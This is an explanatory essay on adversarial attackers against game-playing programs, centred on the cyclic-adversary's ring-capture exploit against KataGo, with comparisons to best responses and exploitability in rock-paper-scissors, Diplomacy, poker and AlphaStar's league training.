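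Measured narrowness depends heavily on the choice of range. Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic-adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, an average of just under 5%. If these two engines are the range, its narrowness against KataGo is about 92 points. But 5% is a remarkable result against such opponents, as one of the researchers pointed out in a comment on a 2023 blog post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Somebody who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the world's top 250. The adversary does this well because both engines also misjudge rings. A range of such engines makes it look like a professional, so human players are the better choice.

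### Four kinds of attacker

A player can be weak or strong against humans in general, and it may or may not have a speciality that works against the victim. This gives four combinations:

| | No speciality | Specialised against the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Weak against humans | GnuGo | The cyclic-adversary |
| Strong against humans | KataGo's 2022 network without search | Kellin Pelrine, using the ring capture |

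GnuGo, an old open-source Go program, is merely weak. It is an estimated 2,099 Elo points weaker than the AlphaZero replica that Timbers and colleagues attacked. By the Elo formula, it would win about one game in 177,000 against the replica.

KataGo's 2022 network without search plays like a weak professional, yet it won less than 1% of its games against the 2019 network with 1,600 visits. An ordinary player that is clearly weaker than its opponent loses, even if it is very good. The cyclic-adversary loses to most amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo stronger than the 2019 version in that match. A strong player without a speciality can still beat an engine by being better at Go, as KataGo did against ELF OpenGo.

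Pelrine is strong by human standards. According to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he was a 6-dan amateur when he played regularly, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess. He is still far weaker than KataGo in ordinary play, so his wins with the ring capture also depend on a speciality. A program with both KataGo's full strength and a speciality would be a clearer example of a strong specialist, but the attempt to train an attacker from a copy of KataGo's network ended without progress.

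### Two equally strong victims

An attacker can be so narrow that it beats one version of an engine and loses to another that is about as strong. Wang and colleagues found one by accident. They had added a rule against early passing to KataGo, which hardly affected its strength. With 2,048 visits each, KataGo with the rule won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

But the rule created a new flaw. In Go, two opposing groups can end up in a standoff called a seki, where whoever plays first loses stones. The right choice is to play elsewhere, or to pass if no useful move remains. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The repaired version has to play into the standoff, after which its opponent can win by 25.5. An attacker trained from an early KataGo network learned to set up these positions. It beat the repaired engine consistently and lost to the original.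 Since the two engines are about equally strong, the victim's general strength can't explain the difference.

However, a narrow attacker may be exploiting a broader flaw. Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker that gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, which lets the attacker revive a dead group. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, but it did much worse against some other versions. Those versions might have lacked the flaw, or the attacker might have been unable to lead them into it. Wu, KataGo's developer, found that older networks also misjudged these positions, so the second explanation is more likely.

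### When random moves are enough

Wang and colleagues also wrote four attackers that have no network and do no search:

- The random player chooses any legal move.
- The edge player chooses random moves as close to the edge as possible.
- The spiral player also starts at the edge, but fills the board in a fixed anticlockwise order.
- The mirror player copies its opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal of the board.

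All four share one sensible rule. If the opponent passes and ending the game there would win it, they pass too.

Almost any human who knows the rules would presumably beat the random player, yet it won every game against a KataGo network from partway through training, playing without search. The edge player also won every game against that network, but it won fewer than half its games against the 2022 network.

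Most of this success came from KataGo passing too early. With the rule against early passing, the mid-training network lost only to the mirror player, and the 2022 network lost to that player very occasionally. A little search had a similar effect, and none of the four did well against the 2022 network when that network used at least 4 visits per move.

A high narrowness score can mean that the attacker suits the victim unusually well, or that the victim loses to all sorts of weak opponents. The random player illustrates this problem with the definition. It wins 100% of its games against the mid-training network and close to none against people, so it scores nearly +100, at least as high as the cyclic-adversary, even though nobody had adapted it to KataGo or to anything else.

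Comparing the attacker with other players of about the same general strength helps to show whether it is a specialist or merely weak. The random player and the edge player both won every game against the mid-training network, which suggests that the network's flaw was so severe that exploiting it didn't take a specialist. The researchers designed these programs after watching their trained attacker, which may have influenced how the edge player chooses moves but not how the random player does.

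The cyclic-adversary passes this test easily. The hard-coded players are also poor at Go, but none of them did well against the 2022 network when it used even a few visits, let alone 4,096, so the ring capture takes more than playing badly in an unusual way.

Specialisation can even make an attacker lose to a very weak opponent. The pass-adversary began its training against the same mid-training network, which loses every game to random moves, and for much of the training it won over 90% of its games against that network. As it adapted to the 2022 network, its win rate against the older one fell to about 22%.

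### A novice against both attackers

The two trained attackers are classified as weak because of their games against people. Tony Wang, a novice, won four games against them, but they were at a disadvantage because they used KataGo's network to predict his moves.

The cyclic-adversary can lose games because it mispredicts KataGo's moves. Wang and colleagues examined ten of its losses to KataGo, and in four of them it had failed to take a ring that it could have captured at once or on its next turn. In some of these cases it had predicted KataGo's moves without allowing for search, and so expected KataGo to leave the ring undefended. The researchers also took five positions in which the attacker had missed a win against KataGo playing with a million visits. When they let the attacker simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Two of the positions needed only 10 simulated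 visits, but one needed 100,000.

The team nevertheless doubts that better predictions would have changed the results against people much. As the cyclic-adversary developed, it began to lose more often to a very early, weak KataGo network while beating much stronger ones. The team's Go expert thinks that the early network doesn't detect the traps. It plays many defensive moves when it is far ahead, whether or not it needs them, and some of them happen to save the group in danger. Human beginners often do the same, so they may be hard to trap even for an attacker that predicts their moves well.

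The cyclic-adversary's beginner's rank comes from a month of public games, a much larger sample but presumably one with the same flaw. A cleaner test of its general strength would let it predict both sides' moves with its own network, as an ordinary engine does. This might improve its results somewhat. The same change seems unlikely to make the pass-adversary a good player, since that adversary lost to Wang by more than 250 points.

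### Average play and the worst case

General strength is an average, and by that measure KataGo is far stronger than its attackers. One could also judge a player by its worst case, its win rate against the opponent that does best against it. With 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the cyclic-adversary, so its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concludes that even the best engines shouldn't be called superhuman, since strong amateurs can learn the ring capture and beat them. A commenter objected that a computer had found this strategy, using 7% to 14% as much compute as it took to train KataGo. The post's author replied that chess players prepare with computers too. A player wins by knowing something the opponent doesn't, regardless of where that knowledge came from.

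The two also disagreed about whether a human champion would do any better. The commenter imagined an attacker that could query a simulated copy of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, millions of times during training. The attacker might well find a way to beat him, but it would then be unclear whether the person who played the moves had really beaten Carlsen. The author agreed that the training would find flaws, but expected that only another top grandmaster could exploit them. The comparison depends on this prediction, which is plausible but can't be tested without a copy of Carlsen.

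Comparing worst cases also has a simpler problem. A human professional loses almost every game to KataGo, so if every opponent counts, KataGo's worst-case win rate of 2.7% is no worse than the professional's. The argument therefore needs a limit on who the opponents are. If they are limited to players who rank as beginners, a professional would hardly ever lose, whereas KataGo loses 97% of its games to one of them. With this limit, the 2022 KataGo was clearly worse than a competent human.

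Tseng and colleagues propose a different standard, human robustness. They imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the engine's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The engine is human-robust against a given set of opponents if there are no moments at which this person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the engine. This standard also depends on the set of opponents, and Tseng and colleagues consider attackers that someone could train with gray-box access and a reasonable amount of compute.

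This is a demanding standard, because the observer chooses when the person takes over, and being asked could itself tell the person that there is something to find. But the right response to the attacks on KataGo isn't hard to find. In the ring captures, the person can usually capture the attacker's group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured. Tseng and colleagues report that an amateur can make the right decision virtually every time. None of the defended engines in their experiments met even the weakest version of the standard.

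The word "intentionally" excludes safety that comes from playing badly. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves, but it may also remove stones that an attacker would need later. Once the beginners learn that those stones can't escape, they stop capturing them, which improves their average play but can make them easier to trap.

The reply to the post is that average strength is still a real property. It predicts KataGo's results against nearly everyone who isn't trying to exploit the ring, even if it is a poor guide to the worst case. A commenter on the post described KataGo as "strongly superhuman unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness", which is about right for the engines of that time.

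Wu's comments there explain how such a serious flaw could barely affect the average. He estimates that large rings of the dangerous kind arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even if KataGo turned a win into a loss in every such game, its average win rate would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points. Between equal players, that is less than one Elo point.

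The two measures can also rank the same pair of engines differently. The hardened KataGo from the arms race usually lost to the ordinary 2022 version, but it lost less often to the most effective attacker known against it at the time. With 4,096 visits it lost 59% of its games to the final attacker, while the ordinary version lost 97% to the original cyclic-adversary. A new attacker could still beat either version more often.

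Average strength depends on how common such attackers are. If one opponent in ten used the ring capture as successfully as the cyclic-adversary, the 2022 KataGo would lose about a tenth of its games without getting worse at ordinary Go.

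## Best responses: why beating one opponent can take less skill

The cyclic-adversary only had to beat one program. In game theory, the ideal solution to such a task is a best response, the strategy that scores highest against one given opponent, whatever it does against others. A strategy here means a complete plan, which gives the probability of each possible move in every situation that could come up. If u(s, t) is the average payoff to a player who uses strategy s against an opponent who uses t, then s is a best response to t when

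u(s, t) ≥ u(s′, t) for every strategy s′

In these terms, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, and an equilibrium strategy is one that belongs to such a pair. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This payoff is the value of the game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees at least this much on average against anyone. With any other strategy, some opponent can push the player below it, and exploitability measures how far:

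exploitability of t = highest payoff any strategy gets against t − value of the game

Here the payoff and the value are both those of the player facing t. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero.

### Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable player

Suppose the winner of each round of rock-paper-scissors gains a point, the loser loses one, and a tie scores zero. The value of the game is zero, and the equilibrium strategy is to play each option a third of the time. Now suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

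| Strategy | Average per round against this opponent | Average per round against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 |
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 |
| Each a third of the time | 0 | 0 |

Paper is the best response because it wins half the rounds, ties a quarter and loses a quarter. The opponent's exploitability is therefore 0.25. Equilibrium play averages zero here because it doesn't take advantage of the opponent's overuse of rock.

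A player who always plays paper loses every round to one who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the predictable player it beats. The player who always plays scissors loses to the predictable player by 0.25 points a round, so the three players form a cycle, like the attacker, KataGo and the novice.

The best response is also easier to carry out than equilibrium play, which requires a player to randomise well enough that nobody can find a pattern. The specialist needs to know only one fact about its opponent.

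### A game for one player

If an opponent never changes its strategy, its individual replies may be unpredictable, but their odds in each position stay the same. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting game as a Markov decision process, a problem in which a single player makes choices and chance settles the rest. Ordinary methods for training one program in a fixed environment then apply. In self-play, however, the opponent changes as the program improves, so a plan that worked earlier may fail later.

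The specialist also needs to handle fewer positions. For example, two players might make ten moves each, with three legal moves at every turn and the opponent starting. A player preparing for any opponent needs a reply to every possible sequence of the opponent's moves. Even if the player's own plan is fixed, that makes 3 + 9 + 27 + ... + 59,049 = 88,572 situations. If the opponent always makes the same move in the same position, only ten of them occur. If it chooses between two moves at every turn, 2,046 can occur. The specialist can play terribly in all the others without losing a game to this opponent.

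The specialist also only has to predict how a position will turn out against this particular opponent, not whether it is good in general. A move that would lose to any competent player is fine if the victim reliably answers it with a blunder. This is how the cyclic-adversary could benefit from stones that were dead by normal standards.

In the imaginary game, the specialist has three choices at each of its ten turns, so there are 59,049 games it could play against an opponent that never varies. If only one of those games is a win, the specialist would have to remember just ten moves, but it might need tens of thousands of attempts to find them.

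### BRBot and SearchBot in Diplomacy

Gray and colleagues compared a program that assumes a fixed opponent with one that looks for an equilibrium. They used "no-press" Diplomacy, a game in which seven players fight over a map of Europe and can't talk to each other. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres. In a draw, players share the points according to the number of centres they hold, so seven equally good players average 14.3% of the points each.

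Blueprint is a neural network trained to imitate human moves from 46,148 online games. Two other programs, BRBot and SearchBot, use it to look ahead. BRBot predicts the other six players' moves with Blueprint and picks the orders that score best against them. SearchBot searches over orders for all seven players, looking for an approximate equilibrium. For later turns, both programs use Blueprint to predict everyone's moves. BRBot's task is simpler because it searches only over its own orders.

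In each match, one copy of a program played six copies of another:

| One copy of | Against six Blueprints | Against six copies of the other program |
|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 11.1% (against SearchBot) |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 17.2% (against BRBot) |

BRBot's assumption is true when it plays Blueprint, and it scores almost 17 points more against Blueprint than SearchBot does. When BRBot plays SearchBot, the assumption is false and BRBot scores below the break-even 14.3%. In the reverse match, SearchBot scores above 14.3%.

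BRBot is much less specialized than the Go attackers. Blueprint scores only 0.9% against six SearchBots, so BRBot is still a far better player than Blueprint. BRBot also did better than SearchBot against both versions of DipNet, an earlier program. Against the version that learned by imitating human games, BRBot scored 67.3% and SearchBot 51.1%. Blueprint is a modified DipNet, so a plan that works against one could easily work against the other.

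BRBot computes a best response for a single turn only. To find one for whole games, Gray and colleagues fixed six copies of a program and trained the seventh player by trial and error. This attacker scored at least 54% against Blueprint. SearchBot was too slow for this training because it needs a minute or more for each turn, so they trained a fast network to imitate it. An attacker scored at least 42% against the imitation. They argue that SearchBot itself is almost certainly harder to exploit, because the imitation is a weaker player. That seems likely, but they didn't measure it directly.

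The top two finishers of the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention were also invited to look for weaknesses in Blueprint and SearchBot. Over 35 games against each program, they averaged 22.5% against six Blueprints and 5.7% against six SearchBots. The SearchBot result is encouraging, although a trained attacker gets far more practice than 35 games.

### A small network against Solly

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained specialist attackers against Solly, their program for a reduced version of Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, each player holds three digits between 1 and 3 and sees only their own hand. Players bid on how many times one digit occurs across all hands, and everyone else must raise the bid or challenge it. At the end of the round, the bidder collects one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it is wrong.

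Solly learned through self-play and did about as well as elite human players, although the human matches were only 100 hands long. Each attacker played against two frozen copies of Solly for a million steps, always from the same seat. The attacker's network had three hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny for a game with roughly 10^17 states. Dewey and colleagues tried layers four times as large, and the bigger attacker won no more than the small one.

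Against a version of Solly with only 10,000 steps of training, the attackers won about 1.0 unit per round. A player who won every round with a successful bid would get 2. Against versions with much more training, the attackers' winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round. In the two-player game, an attacker won 56% of 1,000 hands and about 12 units per 100 hands, a small but clear advantage.

We would expect the fall from 1.0 to 0.25 if self-play was bringing Solly closer to an equilibrium. In a two-player game, even a perfect attacker can win no more on average than the value of the game against an exact equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an extreme case, every strategy averages zero against an opponent who plays each option a third of the time. Equilibrium play doesn't give this guarantee with three players, so Solly's remaining losses don't directly measure how far it is from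 an equilibrium.

Another possible explanation is that the later versions have equally serious flaws that are harder to find. A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how much Solly can lose. The test with the larger network makes it unlikely that the attackers lacked capacity, but a better training method might still have found more.

### Finding the weak line

In a small game, a computer can find an exact best response by working through every possible continuation. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) note in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that the calculation conventionally requires searching the full game tree. Games as large as Go have too many continuations for this, so researchers have to rely on trained attackers instead.

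Timbers and colleagues showed that an attacker's win rate can depend heavily on how it searches for a flaw. When they trained attackers directly against two versions of their AlphaZero replica at 800 visits, the attackers won about 20% of games against one and 40% against the other. They then tried a curriculum that raised the replica's visits from 1 to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800, and reported win rates of "around 90%". Wang and colleagues read the same training curves as showing 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits. Even by the lower figure, training on easier versions first raised the win rate well above 40%. Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica at 800 visits is at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

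In the results without a curriculum, one version of the replica lost to its attacker twice as often as the other did, even though it won about 77% of the games between the two versions. Its flaws may have been worse or only easier to find, and win rates against trained attackers can't show which.

Timbers and colleagues compared two strategies in Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker that researchers use for testing and that is small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. One strategy folds every hand and has an exploitability of 1. The other comes from a few rounds of an equilibrium-finding method and has an exploitability of 1.01. A perfect attacker would win almost the same amount from both, but their attacker took longer to learn to beat the second, more complex strategy.

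Different searches can also give very different estimates of how much one program can lose. Slumbot is a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker without a cap on bets. Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. An earlier attack, built on poker-specific rules, won 522 or 763 from Slumbot, depending on which bets the researchers allowed it to make. When they made it only check or call in the first two betting rounds, its winnings rose to 4,020 or 3,763. The restriction helped even though it removed options, presumably because it led the attacker to positions that its simple rules could handle. The learned attacker of Timbers and colleagues won 1,259 from a reproduction of Slumbot without this kind of hand-tuning.

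### What the specialist gives up

Poker researchers have also measured how a specialist does against players other than its victim. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) tested specialists against seven programs for two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 9 × 10^17 states, too many for an exact calculation at the time, so they used a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical.

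To build a specialist, the researchers first had the victim play up to five million hands against a trivial opponent that calls and raises with equal probability. They counted how often the victim made each choice in each situation of the simplified game, used these counts to model the victim, and computed a best response to the model. Computing the best response takes one pass through the simplified game, so the time it takes is proportional to the game's size. Finding an equilibrium generally takes many such passes.

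The specialists were very good at beating their own victims but poor against almost everyone else. Amounts in the table below are in thousandths of a small bet (the fixed bet of the first two rounds) per hand. Each specialist's average covers all seven victims, including its own, and a near-equilibrium program.

| Victim | Near-equilibrium program against the victim | Best response against the victim | Best response on average | Restricted response against the victim | Restricted response on average |
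|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

A60, a failed experiment, loses 2,170 per hand to its specialist, nearly three times what it would lose by always folding. The near-equilibrium program wins only 93 per hand from it. Yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60, by between 48 and 557 per hand. They had learned to exploit weaknesses that A60 doesn't have, and in doing so had developed weaknesses of their own that even a very bad program could profit from.

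The table also shows how little there is to win from a good opponent. S2298 plays close to an equilibrium. Its specialist wins 33 from it, while the near-equilibrium program, which hadn't adapted to any opponent, wins 17.

Similar victims share some weaknesses. S1239 and S1399 come from the same method and simplified game, and differ only in how long the method ran. The specialist against S1399 won 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the specialist against S1239 did.

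The last two columns concern a compromise that Johanson and colleagues call a restricted Nash response. They imagine an opponent that follows the model t with probability p on each hand, and otherwise plays whatever does the most damage. The player can't tell which of the two it is facing. The restricted response is the strategy s that does best against this mixture, so it maximises

p × u(s, t) + (1 − p) × (average payoff of s against its worst opponent)

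With p = 0, the answer is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is an ordinary best response. No strategy with equal or lower exploitability can win more from the model than the answer does, because such a strategy would do at least as well in the worst case and better against the model, so its total under the formula would be higher.

The rock-paper-scissors player can use the same formula. If it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest, it earns about 0.17 per round on average from the opponent who is fond of rock, and loses at most 0.33 per round on average to anyone. Compared with always playing paper, it keeps two-thirds of the profit for a third of the exploitability. The formula favours this mixture when p is between 2/3 and 8/9. Below that range, the player should use the equilibrium strategy. Above it, the player should always play paper, so even in this simple game,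 pure specialisation requires a lot of confidence in the model.

Johanson and colleagues found the same pattern in poker. As they lowered p from 1, the response's exploitability at first fell steeply, but its winnings from the model fell only a little. For the results in the table, they chose p separately for each victim so that the response's exploitability in the simplified game was close to 100. The restricted response to A60 still won 582 from its victim, six times as much as the near-equilibrium program did. Its worst result against any other program was a loss of 45, compared with a loss of 701 for the full best response to A60.

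Against S1239, the restricted response even did slightly better than the "best" response, 111 to 106. This was possible because both were calculated from a model of the victim and a simplified set of hands, so the "best" response, in exploiting every apparent habit, could have exploited some that weren't real. If both had been calculated exactly in the full game, the restricted response could not have done better.

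The researchers then built two adaptive players, each of which chose among four ready-made specialists during a match. One player's specialists were full best responses to four of the programs, and the other's were restricted responses to the same four. Both played matches of 1,000 hands against those four programs and against two others that had not been used to make the specialists. The player with restricted responses won more from the two new programs than the near-equilibrium program did, while the player with full best responses did poorly against them. The full-response player had a good average against the original four programs only because it beat one of them heavily.

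The more recent *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a single program trained to exploit many weak players, in Leduc poker and in the even smaller game of Kuhn poker. The program won more than a baseline program did against every weak opponent in the test, and in Leduc it came close to breaking even against a computed equilibrium strategy. The paper uses this second result to check that the program didn't lose basic strength in exchange for those gains. The result is some reassurance, since many bad moves in poker lose to an equilibrium strategy, but it doesn't measure exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even against the equilibrium strategy, yet an opponent can beat it every time by playing scissors.

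### Specialists as training partners

DeepMind deliberately trained specialists for AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build an economy and command armies in real time. In such a game, self-play can cycle through the same strategies without making the program harder to beat. DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors, where a program that favours rock learns to switch to paper, later to scissors, and eventually back to rock.

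AlphaStar therefore trained in a league with three kinds of player (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Three main agents, one for each playable race, had to do well against everybody and got extra practice against the opponents that gave them the most trouble. Three "main exploiters" played only against the current main agents, so each was in effect learning a best response to them. Six "league exploiters" trained against all the past players in the league to find shared weaknesses. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters to a network trained on human games, which encouraged them to find new strategies.

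An exploiter could use a strategy that most opponents would easily beat, because its purpose was to expose a flaw in the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such specialist strategies are "not necessarily robust against exploitation". The main agent then faced the strategy in training and had a reason to learn how to counter it.

As training went on, the main exploiters won less often, and the main agents improved against a group of opponents that followed particular human strategies and took no part in the training. Vinyals and colleagues take both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. The second trend is more convincing, since the exploiters may have won less only because the remaining flaws were harder to find between resets.

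After 44 days of training, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the official server. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little opportunity to study it. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the ranking doesn't directly measure how well opponents could exploit it if they played it repeatedly. In comments DeepMind published with the results, the professional player Grzegorz Komincz said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

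## What the Go attacker's advantage consists of

Preparing for one fixed opponent can be much easier than preparing for everyone, so it is tempting to explain the Go attackers' wins by their specialisation. For the cyclic-adversary, the argument goes like this:

1. It is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.
2. It beats KataGo almost every time, so something other than general strength must explain its wins.
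3. Unlike the many players who lose to KataGo, it trained against versions of KataGo and nobody else.
4. Its narrow training is therefore the reason it wins.

The first three steps are true, but the fourth doesn't follow, because narrow training isn't the only unusual thing about these games. KataGo has a blind spot for rings. The attacker can run KataGo's network to predict its replies, which an ordinary opponent can't do. The attacker has also learned an exploit, a way of playing that turns the blind spot into a win. Any of these might explain the results instead.

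The four explanations imply different results. If the advantage comes from narrow training, the attacker should do worse against opponents it didn't train on, and a player without such training shouldn't be able to copy the attack. If it comes from the blind spot, the attack should work against any engine with the same flaw. If it comes from access to the network, predicting the opponent's moves more accurately should bring more wins, and an attacker without those predictions should fail. If knowing the exploit is enough, anyone who learns it should win.

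### Playing a different KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against the 2022 KataGo network and another against a weaker network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. They tested both attackers against both networks, and each did better against the network it had trained against, at both low and high visit counts. The first attacker therefore had more trouble with the weaker network than with the stronger one, which makes sense only if training had fitted the attacker to the particular network it trained against.

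As the pass-adversary trained, its win rate against the older network eventually fell from over 90% to about 22%. This shows that it specialised, but not that it won by specialising. It was already winning over 90% of games against the 2022 network before it got worse against the older one, so the later specialisation could have added only a few percentage points. The older network also still had its flaw, since it passes too early even against random moves.

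The same training method produced a less narrow attacker the second time. The finished cyclic-adversary was tested against three networks. It does well against the mid-training network and the 2022 network, each with the repair against early passing added, and badly only against a very early one. A plausible reason is that many versions of KataGo misjudge rings in much the same way but differ more in when they decide to pass. How narrow an attacker is seems to depend on the exploit as well as the training.

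Broader training may even help. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers, both of which finished against the same victim, the hardened KataGo from the last round of their arms race. The attacker that had trained through all nine rounds won 66% of its games against the December 2023 network with 256 visits, which neither attacker had trained against. The attacker that had skipped the earlier rounds won 4%. The more successful attacker also used about five times as much compute, so the variety of its opponents may not fully explain the difference.

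### A flaw that shows without an attacker

If the blind spot belongs to KataGo, it should show up even when nobody is attacking. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking positions with a ring and changing one or two stones to break it. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone alters the score by at most a point and doesn't affect which groups survive or which moves are best. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two positions very differently.

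Tseng and colleagues found the same error in their transformer program on a small 11 by 11 board. In a ring position that Black should win, the program with 512 visits gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

Wang and colleagues also compared what happens inside KataGo's network in such pairs of positions. At layer 26, a few of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and the same channels stood out in three pairs. They didn't stand out in a control pair where the ring was already broken and the change didn't affect it. Later versions of KataGo trained on ring positions also differed from the 2022 network in these channels. The error may start in earlier layers, but it clearly concerns rings and doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

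Other engines make the same mistake. The cyclic-adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it used KataGo's network to predict their moves. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000. At these settings, both engines usually beat KataGo with 128 visits, which is roughly the number of visits at which KataGo surpasses the best humans.

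The samples are small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% and from 1% to 8%. Even the low ends are far above what a beginner would normally achieve. The attacker also won 2.5% of its games against the transformer program with 512 visits, again without further training. Since the flaw appears in such different networks, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play. An engine whose only opponent plays exactly as it does may have little incentive to explore unusual positions.

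The wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo show that the attack can work without training on the victim or access to its network. But the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to around 5%, as one would expect of a specialist facing an unfamiliar opponent. Both results are possible if the engines share a flaw that the attacker is good at exploiting only in the one it trained against.

An attacker also needs a way to bring about the positions that expose a flaw. Michael Dennis, a member of Wang's team, built a position in which Black can always win by following a simple rule, which is to connect two of its groups whenever White threatens to separate them. KataGo, playing Black against a copy of itself, loses 40% of the games that start there. But the position looks nothing like a normal game, and an opponent would have to steer KataGo into it. KataGo's ring problem is more serious because an attacker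 can make rings appear.

### What access to the network adds

The attacker's search depends on predicting KataGo's replies. Against KataGo with 8 visits, the pass-adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search, compared with 15% when it predicted replies from KataGo's network alone. The attacker's own network was the same in both tests. Simulating the search takes more computation, but that alone doesn't explain the improvement, because giving the attacker more visits with the simpler predictions didn't raise its win rate.

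Even accurate predictions helped the attacker little once KataGo had 16 visits, presumably because its search then covered what would happen after it passed. Access makes a flaw easier to exploit, but the pass-adversary's losses to the repaired KataGo show that an attacker with access still needs a flaw.

Further training seems to have made the cyclic-adversary less dependent on good predictions of KataGo's replies. An older version, trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits, won every test game when it simulated KataGo's search, but its results with the simpler predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. The finished version did so well with the simpler predictions that simulating the search brought no improvement, at least against KataGo with up to 128 visits. It may have learned to set traps that work even when KataGo's exact replies are hard to predict.

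Access to KataGo's network may still have been important during training, when the attacker also used the network to choose its moves. Nobody has trained a comparable attacker without that access, so we don't know how much longer finding an exploit would have taken.

### The expert who learned from the game records

Kellin Pelrine's games are the hardest case for the argument from specialisation. He studied the cyclic adversary's games and then played without computer help. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the KGS server at the time. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

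He also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. Handicap stones are extra moves at the start of the game, and a top human with nine of them would beat almost any opponent. In the nine-stone game, the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start, which made the group slightly harder to set up. By move 141 he had surrounded this ring of stones, but so loosely that the bot could easily have saved it. The bot missed every chance and resigned at move 227.

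Pelrine is no narrow specialist. He was already a strong all-round player when he learned the ring capture, and he couldn't consult the bot's network. A comparison with the attackers shows which ingredients the ring capture can do without:

| Match | Narrow training | Victim has the flaw | Access to the victim's network | Attacker has learned the exploit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic-adversary against the 2022 KataGo, 4,096 visits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won 97% |
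| Pass-adversary against the repaired KataGo | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Won none |
| Attacker started from KataGo's own network, against KataGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No progress in 50 million steps |
| Cyclic-adversary against Leela Zero | Only on KataGo | Yes | No | Yes | Won 6% |
| Pelrine against JBXKata005 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Won 14 of 15 |

In the two matches that the attacker usually won, the victim had the flaw and the attacker had a method for exploiting it. The attacker had both narrow training and access in one of these matches, and neither in the other.

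Pelrine's case shows that "knowing the exploit" means something more than repeatedly winning with the ring capture. Pelrine learned the exploit from a neural network's game records, and it then spread to other people, who have used it against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Since people can learn and use the exploit too, the advantage can't depend on the peculiarities of one small network.

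Pelrine's results also suggest that narrowness can be a disadvantage. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits, and he also beat it at 100,000 visits. The cyclic-adversary won only 6% of its games against it. Nine games are a small sample, and Leela Zero used far more visits against the cyclic-adversary than in those nine games. Still, the cyclic-adversary mostly failed to exploit a flaw that Leela Zero evidently had. It had learned to use the ring capture against KataGo, while a player who understands why the capture works can adjust to a new opponent.

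Some exploits are harder for people to copy. Pelrine later tried several attacks from the experiments of Tseng and colleagues, with mixed results:

- He beat the transformer program with 65,536 visits by capturing a ring, and this was the easiest of the attacks to carry out.
- An attack with an unusually large ring worked on his third attempt, against the December 2023 KataGo with 4,096 visits.
- Another ring attack depended on a precise arrangement of stones. It took him more than 20 attempts against the same network with 512 visits.
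- The "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, worked when KataGo had one visit. Several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

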